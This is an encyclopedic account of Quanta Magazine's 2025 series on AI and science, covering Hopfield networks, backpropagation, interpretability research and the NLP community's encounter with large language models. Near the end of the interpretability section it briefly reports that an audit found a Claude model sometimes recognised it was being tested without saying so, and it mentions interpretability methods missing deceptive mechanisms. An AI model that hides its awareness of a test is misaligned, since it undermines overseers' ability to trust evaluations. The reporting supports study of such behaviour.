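# Quanta Magazine's special series "Science, Promise and Peril in the Age of AI"

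## What the series contains and how it was made

*Science, Promise and Peril in the Age of AI* is a package of articles, explainers and other pieces about artificial intelligence (AI) and its effect on scientific research. Quanta Magazine, an online magazine about basic science and mathematics, published it on 30 April 2025. The Simons Foundation, a private American funder of research, launched Quanta and funds it. The magazine is editorially independent and states on its front page that its articles do not represent the foundation's views. Some references wrongly date the AI series to 2024, when Quanta's special series was "The Unraveling of Space-Time", published in September.

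Two technical terms recur throughout the series. A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected mathematical units, and training on data sets the strengths of the connections. A large language model, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Ben Brubaker, Quanta's staff writer for computer science, introduced the series to subscribers a few days after it appeared. Experts disagree about where AI is going and even about what it can do now. In *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Brubaker (2025) attributed this partly to how AI systems are made. Engineers normally specify how a machine works, but AI systems learn by trial and error and develop internal mechanisms that nobody really understands, so one observer sees advanced reasoning where another sees parroting. The series addresses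 this in three parts. Input covers the origins of AI, Black Box covers present systems and the difficulty of seeing inside them, and Output covers what may happen to science and mathematics.

### The pieces

Two sources give different counts of the series' contents. The Simons Foundation promised seven pieces of original reporting and four extras, eleven in total, in its 30 April announcement, *New Series From Quanta Magazine Explores AI’s Impact on Science*. Quanta called the series "10-part" in its review of the year, *The Year in Computer Science* (2025).

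Ten is the number that can be verified: nine texts and one video. The four extras are easy to identify. They are John Pavlus's glossary, *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean*; the illustrated guide *How Can AI ID a Cat?*; a page of predictions, *Where Do Scientists Think This Is All Going?*; and the video. That leaves six reported articles:

- Elise Cutts's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*
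- Yasemin Saplakoglu's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*
- Brubaker's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*
- Pavlus's *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*
- Gregory Barber's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*
- Jordana Cepelewicz's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*

The foundation did not list its seven pieces by title. The seventh may be one that Quanta held back or counted differently, or the number may be a mistake. Brubaker counted six writers, which matches the bylines.

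| Part | Piece | By | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* | John Pavlus | A glossary of 19 terms |
| Input | *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* | Yasemin Saplakoglu | How artificial neurons differ from living ones |
| Input | *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* | Elise Cutts | How the physics of odd magnetic alloys led to new neural networks |
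| Black Box | *How Can AI ID a Cat?* | Ben Brubaker, with graphics by Mark Belan | How a neural network learns to sort images |
| Black Box | *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* | Ben Brubaker | How researchers study the insides of language models |
| Black Box | *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* | John Pavlus | An oral history of language researchers' encounter with large language models |
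| Output | *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* | Gregory Barber | AI that proposes research ideas, and scientists' reactions |
| Output | *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* | Jordana Cepelewicz | What mathematicians will do if machines can prove theorems |
| Output | *Where Do Scientists Think This Is All Going?* | Scientists, in their own words | Forecasts for the next five to ten years |
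| Video | *How to Build an ‘Artificial Scientist’* | Emily Buder | A profile of the physicist Mario Krenn |

In his glossary, one of the extras, Pavlus takes positions on disputed words. He calls "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts, common but controversial. He defines "reasoning" as a chain of prompts that a model writes for itself, and adds that not everyone accepts the resemblance to real reasoning. Under "benchmark", a standard set of tasks for measuring AI systems, he cautions that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, appeared to do very well on a reasoning test but had exploited the fact that the word "not" often turned up in the correct answers. Without that pattern, its score fell to chance.

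Brubaker and Belan's guide to neural networks relies on pictures, with animated plots providing much of the explanation. It starts with a map of two invented regions, Triangle Territory and Square State, and builds in stages to images of 2,500 pixels. Pavlus's glossary entry on neural networks refers readers to the guide, so a newcomer can learn the definitions and then the mechanics before reading the longer articles.

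### How Quanta made it

Quanta's computer science desk conceived the series, and Michael Moyer, the magazine's executive editor, led it. Moyer explained in the Simons Foundation announcement that he and his colleagues kept hearing from scientists and mathematicians whose fields were changing, and felt that Quanta could add context and "humanity" to the story. Three illustrators each drew for one part of the series: Irene Pérez for Input, James O'Brien for Black Box and Sally Caulwell for Output.

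Quanta's writers interviewed close to 100 experts, a large number for a magazine, including computer scientists, biologists, physicists and mathematicians. They ended each interview by asking where all this will go in the next five to ten years, and the answers became the predictions page. The interviews are useful, but they are not a survey of scientific opinion. The writers chose whom to call, and 19 of the experts appear in a single article, the oral history of natural language processing (NLP), which combines engineering and science to enable computers to work with human language.

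Pavlus spent four months on that article. In *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025), an issue of his newsletter *Curious For A Living*, he explained that he wanted to record what a scientific upheaval feels like to the people inside it, since readers had already heard plenty about results. He also published some on-the-record quotations that were cut from the article for length. The article consists almost entirely of the researchers' own words, with short linking passages, under chapter titles such as "The Wars of The Roses".

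Two details affect how much readers can rely on the series. First, Saplakoglu's article quotes Jenelle Feather, then a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute, the research arm of the Simons Foundation, which funds Quanta. Nothing suggests that this link shaped the article, but Quanta and the foundation have overlapping professional contacts even though Quanta is editorially independent. Second, Quanta added an editor's note to Barber's article on 19 May 2025 because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had disowned a study that the article describes at length. Quanta left the text unchanged except for an asterisk at every reference to the study.

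### The usual single story, and two other series

Most of what Quanta publishes is a single story about one result, question or researcher. A good example from later the same year is *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (Brubaker, 2025), an interview with Naomi Saphra, a research fellow at Harvard University's Kempner Institute, published on 24 September. It contains a short introduction to her field, followed by her answers to Brubaker's questions, condensed and edited.

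The subject is interpretability, the attempt to find the mechanisms inside a trained model, which his explainer in the series also covers. Saphra thinks most of her colleagues look at the wrong moment. They ask what each part of a finished model does, while she studies the training that produced it. She draws a comparison with evolutionary biology, where an organ may be left over from an ancestor that needed it. A structure inside a model may likewise have formed early in training and no longer matter.

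She gave Brubaker the example of units in image-recognition networks that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers intervened during training to stop such units from forming, the network performed better, although a researcher who examined only the finished network would naturally conclude that it needed them.

Saphra also objected to experiments that switch off a unit in a fully trained model to see which abilities suffer. If the model becomes bad at French, the unit may have been handling French, or it may just have had strong connections to the rest of the model.

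Her own method is to look for a structure and an ability that appear together. In one kind of language model, she and her colleagues saw an internal structure form and, immediately afterwards, a rapid improvement on difficult points of grammar. She also compares training runs that began from different random values. If a structure and a behaviour go together across many runs, with other things held equal, the link is probably real. The main obstacle is access, because companies seldom release snapshots from the middle of training, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one run of a large model.

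The interview also covers Saphra's biography. During her doctorate, a neurological disease left her unable to type or write by hand, and she chose a topic few others were working on because she could not win a race to publish. The interview presents her case in depth but includes no response from researchers who disagree. Brubaker's explainer in the series instead briefly surveys methods and puzzles, quoting Martin Wattenberg of Harvard and Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind. Much of it concerns the kind of experiment on finished models that Saphra finds insufficient. Someone who read only the series would learn what the methods are and that their results can mislead, but would miss her argument that the problem is partly that researchers study models after they are finished.

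The series also drew on people Quanta had already covered individually. Quanta Magazine's *John Pavlus* page lists his interviews with Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, in April 2024 and with the physicist Lenka Zdeborová that October. Pavlick appears again in the oral history, and Zdeborová in Cutts's article on physics. Pavlus had also written separate explainers on machine learning and on how words are coded as numbers, but the series added a reading order and a common question.

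"The Unraveling of Space-Time" was Quanta's first special series on this scale. Quanta's page for the writer Amanda Gefter includes an interview with the philosopher Karen Crowther and a portrait of the physicist John Wheeler, both dated 25 September 2024. A third series, "How We Came To Know Earth", followed on 15 September 2025. Quanta's archive of climate science pieces includes a photographic essay on how scientists gather measurements, an infographic on greenhouse gases and a history of climate models. All three series mix formats, and Quanta published a group of pieces from each on a single day.

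They differ more in how they relate to their subjects. The climate series explains the basics of a long-established science, and the space-time series covers an open problem in theoretical physics. For the AI series, the writers reported on a technology that was changing month by month and had disrupted the work of many of the experts they interviewed.

### What accompanied the series

Buder's video is part of the series, since Quanta lists it on the series page and embeds it in Barber's article. It was already circulating in March 2025, before the series was published.

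On 1 May, Quanta's podcast *The Joy of Why* released *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025), an episode with Pavlick about whether language models understand the words they produce. Quanta's *What's up in Neural networks* page lists the episode separately from the series, though its date and guest make it easy to mistake for an eleventh piece.

Three of the six writers discussed their articles on *The Quanta Podcast*, a weekly programme hosted by Samir Patel, Quanta's editor-in-chief. Saplakoglu appeared in the first episode, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. Cepelewicz followed on 27 May in *Math and Beauty in the Age of AI* (2025), and Pavlus on 29 July in *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (2025), which lasted about half an hour. Quanta also scheduled a two-hour Reddit session for 6 May, in which Pavlus and Brubaker would answer readers' questions.

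### Reception

The space-time series won the National Magazine Award for Best Single-Topic Issue. The AI series has no known awards, and there is no known substantial published review of it as a whole. At the end of 2025, Quanta's editors included the series' oral history and Cepelewicz's article on mathematics among the year's highlights in computer science.

Outside responses were short or dealt with one article. A laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, posted a recommendation of a line or two, *Fascinating special issue at Quanta Magazine* (2025), on the day of publication. Mind Matters, a news and commentary site about natural and artificial intelligence, responded to Saplakoglu's article with *Artificial Intelligence Is Nothing Like a Brain — or a Mind* (2025). Its headline repeats the first half of hers but omits "and That's OK", which points to her case for comparing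 brains and machines despite their differences.

The oral history started a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *When ChatGPT broke the field of NLP*. One academic, who posts as teruakohatu and had worked at the edge of the field, said from experience that large language models had made much of its earlier research obsolete. The commenter defended some older tools, such as VADER, a program that rates whether a text is positive or negative. VADER has flaws, the commenter said, but it is far cheaper to run than a language model for a rough picture of a large body of text.

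## How neural networks arose and why they are hard to understand

Five pieces in the series explain where the idea of neural networks came from, how training works, how a network differs from a brain, and what researchers find when they look inside one. The idea came from a theory of the brain that turned out to be wrong. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that each brain cell, or neuron, is a logic device that either fires or stays silent, and that a network of such devices can carry out simple calculations. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls this framework "complete rubbish" in Saplakoglu's Quanta Magazine article, because nervous systems are not wired that way. The theory still proved fruitful. When John von Neumann outlined the modern digital computer in 1945, he cited only McCulloch and Pitts's paper, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights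 on how to create intelligence*.

### One neuron and a straight line

The perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, was the first neural network that could learn. Its creator, the computer scientist Frank Rosenblatt, gave each connection a weight, a number that set how much an input counted towards the output. The machine adjusted its weights according to whether its predictions were right. Rosenblatt took the idea from psychology, where Donald Hebb had pointed out in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use.

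Brubaker and Belan's Quanta Magazine guide describes an artificial neuron that uses a point's longitude *x* and latitude *y* to decide whether the point lies in Triangle Territory or Square State. The neuron multiplies the inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂, adds the products, and then adds a bias, b, which shifts the total towards one answer. A total well above zero gives an output near 1, for Triangle Territory, and a total well below zero gives an output near 0, for Square State. The output switches along the straight line w₁x + w₂y + b = 0. Training starts with random values for the weights and bias, so the line starts in the wrong place. Each time the neuron misclassifies a known point, an algorithm changes these values slightly and the line moves towards that point.

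The perceptron could not learn to separate classes that no straight line divides. If each pair of diagonally opposite corners of a square forms a class, any line leaves at least one corner on the wrong side. In Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024), the physicist Leo van Hemmen recalls that the training algorithm could run forever on such classes without settling, which was "a big shock". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions particular networks could not represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that these results contributed to the field's temporary decline. Saplakoglu attributes the decline only to weak computers and scarce funding, so the series leaves out the mathematical reason.

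### Memory as a landscape

The revival drew on the physics of magnets. Cutts's Quanta Magazine article begins with spin glasses, alloys such as gold containing a little iron. Below a certain temperature, they keep some magnetisation after an external magnet is removed. Physicists model them as "spins", one per atom, each pointing up or down. In ordinary iron, neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, so all the spins settle into one direction. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick modelled a spin glass by letting every spin interact with every other, at random strengths. Hardly any arrangement of spins can then minimise the energy of every interaction at once. The model's energy landscape has many valleys, and the one it settles in depends on where it starts.

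In 1982, John Hopfield, a physicist who had gone looking for a problem in neuroscience, replaced the spins with neurons. He chose the valleys he wanted, each of which would serve as a memory, and worked backward to the interactions that would produce them.

Cutts explains this without equations, but a network of four units is enough to show it. Hopfield's own units took the values 0 and 1. The arithmetic is simpler with +1 and −1, as for spins. The energy of the network is

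E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit *i*, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*, and the sum counts every pair once. To store a pattern *p*, set wᵢⱼ = pᵢ pⱼ. Units that agree in the pattern get a connection of +1 and units that differ get −1, a version of Hebb's rule.

Store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) and then damage it by flipping the last unit, which gives (+1, −1, +1, +1). Each pair of units now contributes as follows:

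| Pair | Connection wᵢⱼ | wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, damaged | wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 and 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Energy E** | | **0** | **−6** |

The fourth unit updates by multiplying the state of each other unit by its connection and adding the results: (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −3. The total is negative, so the unit switches to −1, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −6. The other three units keep their states whenever they update, so the update order doesn't matter here.

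With two units wrong, the energy is +2 and any unit would flip if updated next. Depending on which one updates first, the network ends at the stored pattern or at its mirror image, (−1, +1, −1, +1), whose energy is also −6. A badly damaged cue can therefore lead to the wrong memory.

A Hopfield network stores several patterns by adding up the connection strengths that each one needs, so all the memories share the same connections. A fragment of one memory is usually enough to recover the whole memory, whereas an ordinary computer finds data by its address and returns the wrong data if the address is slightly wrong. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 to 100 neurons.

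Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski then added randomness. Hopfield's network only moves downhill in energy, so it stops in the nearest valley. Their Boltzmann machine sometimes moves uphill, and given enough time it visits the whole landscape, though it spends most of its time in low-energy states. In 1983 they found a way to adjust the connections so that the training examples became likely states. They also added hidden units that do not encode the data directly, which let the machine capture what the examples have in common. After training on several versions of the numeral 3, such a machine can produce new ones. It was an early generative model, though too slow for most practical uses.

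Cutts also connects Hopfield's work to current systems. In 2016 Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov of IBM Research showed that the Hopfield network belongs to a family of models with different storage capacities. In 2020 another team found that a key part of the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, belongs to the same family. Krotov and his colleagues have made a similar case for diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. They argue that as a modern Hopfield network is fed more data, its landscape becomes so rugged that it tends to settle on an invented memory instead of a real one. It then behaves as a diffusion model and creates new images.

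These links do not quite support the article's title, *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, three years before anyone showed its connection to Hopfield networks, so the connection explains the design after the fact. Krotov hopes to use it to guide future designs. He and his colleagues have built an "energy transformer", and he thinks engineers could design such networks around a chosen energy landscape instead of working mostly by trial and error, as they do now.

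### How training finds a cat

Today's networks learn by another method, backpropagation, which Hinton and his colleagues made widely known in 1986. It suits networks in which signals pass in one direction through successive layers of neurons. As Physics Today explains, the programmer first defines an error function that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The method requires neurons whose outputs vary smoothly, because an on-off switch has no useful derivative.

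With extra layers, a network is no longer limited to straight-line boundaries. Each neuron in a later layer combines the boundaries drawn by earlier ones, so the network can fit a border of almost any shape. Brubaker and Belan extend this idea from maps to pictures. A greyscale pixel is a number between 0 and 1, so two pixels define a point on a plane, three define a point in ordinary space, and a picture of 50 by 50 pixels defines a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. All the cat pictures lie in some complicated region of that space. Training moves the boundary until it surrounds the region, and the network can then classify pictures it has never seen. To recognise several kinds of object, the network needs only more outputs, one for each region.

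The guide says only that "an automated algorithm" adjusts the parameters, which is enough for its purpose but leaves out how hard this was in deep networks. With five or more layers, some of the derivatives became so small that training took impractically long. In the early 2000s Hinton found a way around this. He treated each pair of neighbouring layers as a simplified Boltzmann machine, trained the pairs in turn, and then applied backpropagation to the whole network. Within a few years graphics processors were fast enough that the method was no longer needed. Graham Taylor, one of Hinton's former students, told Physics Today that the excitement it caused still mattered because it drew new people into the field.

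### What a network shares with a brain

By then networks owed little to biology. A human brain, Saplakoglu writes, has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, and the neurons vary enormously in shape and function. Matching the complexity of one neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. Even in a maggot, the neuron that signals when the body has stretched too far has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the body stretches. The brain also releases neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that spread across whole regions and change those regions' behavior over seconds or minutes. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Saplakoglu he would have no idea where to put those in an artificial network.

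The brain does all this on about 20 watts, roughly what two LED bulbs use. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, said no neural network could ever operate on so little. Small networks already run on phones, so his claim makes sense only for networks with something like a brain's range of abilities. Leo Kozachkov, then at IBM Research, doubted that the comparison is fair, because nobody has settled whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as part of the brain's training.

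Two of Saplakoglu's interviewees described differences beyond anatomy. Cobb said that neural networks "do not understand anything", and Ramaswamy said that they have "no way to reason" as a human brain does. But Ev Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has found similarities between networks and brains. In 2024 her team reported that different networks develop activity resembling one another's and the brain's, and in another study they found that networks and people process sentences in similar ways. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, image-recognition networks and monkey brains also respond alike to the same pictures, although nothing in the networks' training required it. Researchers work out the relation between the two from some of the data and test it on the rest, so the match is not just a result of fitting the data.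 Similar activity is still weak evidence about understanding, because it shows which inputs a system treats as alike but not what the system does with them.

Evidence from 2026 bears more directly on reasoning. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, Anthropic's researchers used it to find a small "workspace" of concepts used in multi-step reasoning. For example, to answer a question about the currency of Mozart's birthplace, the model must first identify Austria, which the question doesn't mention. The model's answer causally depends on these intermediate concepts.

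Networks can reason, so Ramaswamy's claim is defensible only if it means that they do not reason the way brains do. He also thought that biological detail would help greatly, and his team found in preliminary work that networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. But the models that now reason well largely lack such detail.

Cobb's claim is harder to test, and linguists dispute the same point about language models. He uses "knowledge" to mean something that even a maggot acquires by dealing with its surroundings, so a network trained only on text lacks it by definition. But if understanding means holding a concept and using it to reach a conclusion, the 2026 findings count against his claim.

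Pavlus's Quanta Magazine glossary defines the terms used in such arguments for newcomers. Embeddings, for instance, are long lists of numbers that work like coordinates, so that "dog" lies close to "puppy" and far from "risotto". Pavlus applies "hallucinations" to seven-fingered hands in generated images as well as to invented facts, and says there is no foolproof way to prevent them. His definition of "reasoning" as a chain of prompts that a model writes for itself is now out of date. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

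### Opening a language model

Under "model", Pavlus notes that a network encodes any feature of its data that improves its performance, whether or not the feature makes sense to a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can read every parameter, a number set during training, and every activation, the value that a component produces for a given input. In his Quanta explainer, Brubaker compares this data to a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron. Researchers can also edit parameters, which changes the model permanently, or activations, which changes its response only while the edit is in place.

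A common way to edit activations is to add a steering vector. To make a medical chatbot less likely to give in when a patient objects, researchers feed the model pairs of sentences, one that holds to an assessment and one that abandons it. They record the activations at one layer, compute the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence, and add a multiple of that difference at the same layer whenever the chatbot writes. Barez and colleagues report that this works for several behaviours but often fails on inputs unlike those used to build the vector.

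Researchers can also copy activations from one run of a model into another, and have used this to find where a model stores a fact. Brubaker writes that this method can mislead, because researchers can sometimes change the fact by editing a different part of the model. He names no study, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a matching result. Asma Ghandeharioun, whom Brubaker quotes, is a co-author of that paper.

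They worked with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". When the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then copied activations from the original run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and checked which copies made "Seattle" likely again. Layers whose activations restore the answer seem to hold the fact.

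Next they edited the model to give a false answer, trying different layers for each of 652 facts. Edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the greatest possible change, although many of the facts seemed to be stored elsewhere. Every other layer they tried except the last gave more than 96%. At layer 6, the correlation between how strongly the layer seemed to hold a fact and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8%. The copying experiment still shows where information passes through the model, but it gives almost no help in deciding where to edit.

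Duplication may be part of the reason. Brubaker reports that some models contain many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. Barez and colleagues explain that transformers usually have more parameters than they need, so the same information can be stored in several places. A component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Early editing methods damaged models' general abilities, but AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) largely avoid this.

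The last surprise Brubaker lists is "emergent self-repair", a phrase from the subtitle of a Google DeepMind paper. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences, such as one naming the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer, a part of the model that moves information between words, by replacing its output with output from unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer than before, partly compensating for the disabled layer. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2022 and called it backup behaviour.

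The model compensated for switched-off components even though it had trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and so encourages spare capacity. When switching off a component changes little, researchers therefore can't tell from that result alone whether the component is unimportant or another has taken over its work.

Later work found that layers counteract one another even when nobody interferes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the model's calculation, using a scale from −1 for opposite contributions to +1 for identical ones. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each partly undid what the one before had added. The pattern appeared in five of seven families of open models and developed during training. In one model, it was absent 5% of the way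 through training and had begun to appear by 21%. The researchers suggest that one layer adds possible ideas and the next removes those that do not fit. Information that a researcher finds in one layer may therefore be gone by the next.

### How much is legible in 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) that the field had been too pessimistic. Much of the difficulty in understanding networks came from neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The best-known one, in an image-recognition network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Most researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, and began training second networks to separate those concepts. Cammarata helped to establish that view but now calls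 it a misreading, and thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined in one modern language model have a single main job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only this description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. However, it only had to tell passages that did from random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on related subjects. The researchers also accept that some neurons do several unrelated jobs.

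The essay drew strong objections, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what individual neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce an answer.

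Explanations of much smaller systems have also needed repeated correction. In 2023 one team explained how small networks learn the operations of group theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third found both incomplete. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. They want researchers to state how much of a model they examined, since a search that covers 30% of it can easily miss the part responsible for deception. Saphra also wants researchers to study training, not just finished models.

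Two of the largest teams have adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, described a similar change a year later. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of bad behaviour and catching problems that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. One of its tools, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns activations into plain-language explanations. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found that the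 model sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

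## How language researchers met ChatGPT, and what the series says about danger

NLP researchers had to work with these opaque models before most other scientists did. John Pavlus's oral history in Quanta Magazine begins in the summer of 2017, when the transformer arrived. Ellie Pavlick heard Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, present it to visiting academics. Uszkoreit stressed that the design used no insights from the study of language, and his audience came away thinking it was "all just hacks". Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale University, remembers his team deciding that transformers would not last. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin still considers the transformer the wrong way to model language, but he had not realised how much a wrong model could do with enough data.

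BERT followed in October 2018 and broke records on many benchmarks. Researchers wrote harder benchmarks, and models soon mastered those too. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results submitted to one leaderboard and saw that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas. His colleagues generally assumed that going far beyond BERT would take new breakthroughs, but Bowman began to ask what a few more years of scaling would bring.

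### The octopus argument

By 2020 researchers were arguing bitterly about whether such models understood language. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was tired of having the same argument on Twitter, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University suggested settling it in a peer-reviewed paper. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, begin with definitions. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is a relation between the two:

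M ⊆ E × I

Each member of M is a pair (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. A language model's training data contain expressions but no intents, and nothing in the data shows which go together, so the model cannot learn M. More text does not help, because it adds only more expressions.

They illustrate this with a story. A and B, two English speakers on separate desert islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

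The octopus handles small talk well, because those messages only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who needs to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected words to the things they refer to.

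Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but never shown a program running, and argued that it could not work out what a program would output. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get some meaning from the tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them, in which case it would be learning from more than form.

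Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, answered in a blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He first defended the story against critics who treated it as a test for language models. The blogger Gwern Branwen had shown that GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, could answer the paper's arithmetic questions and, with coaxing, give reasonable advice about the bear. Michael thought such tests missed the point, since the story illustrates what information the octopus lacks.

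His own objection was that the octopus may lack very little. Suppose it has learned from the messages where every colour word falls between light and dark, warm and cool, and saturated and washed out, without knowing what those six terms refer to. If it then swims ashore and A shows it an example of each, it can use "lavender" correctly, although it learned most of what it needed from the messages. Unit tests give a model a similar link between text and meaning. To predict the next characters after "assertEquals(f(x),", the model has to work out the value of f(x), and no developer needs to point those lines out. If such small links are enough, Bender and Koller have shown only that text cannot supply the last piece of meaning.

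Michael still thought they had a point about how people use models. A model learns from encyclopedia entries, news reports and popular beliefs, which often but not always agree with the facts. Nothing in its training singles out the true statements, so users who want facts must define that goal themselves.

Michael's side has won the argument about what models can do. Bender and Koller had argued that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, and GPT-3 managed some of it the same year. Their argument from definitions still holds, but only for systems that learn from form alone. Developers now also train models on images, people's ratings and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller accept that such additions could teach meaning. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends giving their paper to undergraduates together with the natural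 counter-arguments.

### GPT-3 divides the field

Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, told Quanta Magazine that he had planned to ask GPT-3 logic questions, watch it fail and show his group that its abilities were a "party trick" based on memorised text. After repeated informal tests, he had to admit to the group that it was much more than that. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania gave GPT-3 the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on, and thought he could reproduce five years of one student's work in a month.

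OpenAI kept GPT-3's code private and charged for access, so for a while many researchers frowned on papers mainly about it. Some dismissed such work as "API science", after the interface through which outsiders send requests to a company's model. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen dropped plans for another benchmark because she felt she would be testing a company's product for free.

Meanwhile Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked Bender whether anyone had written about the drawbacks of ever larger models. Her question led to a joint paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without regard to what they mean. The paper traces the growth in model size from BERT's 340 million parameters to 1.57 trillion in Google's Switch-C.

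"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites an estimate that training one transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an automated search for the best design. A single training run for a basic BERT model used about as much energy as a flight across America. The paper also questions whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to bear the climate harm from English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there, and this point doesn't depend on the higher figure.

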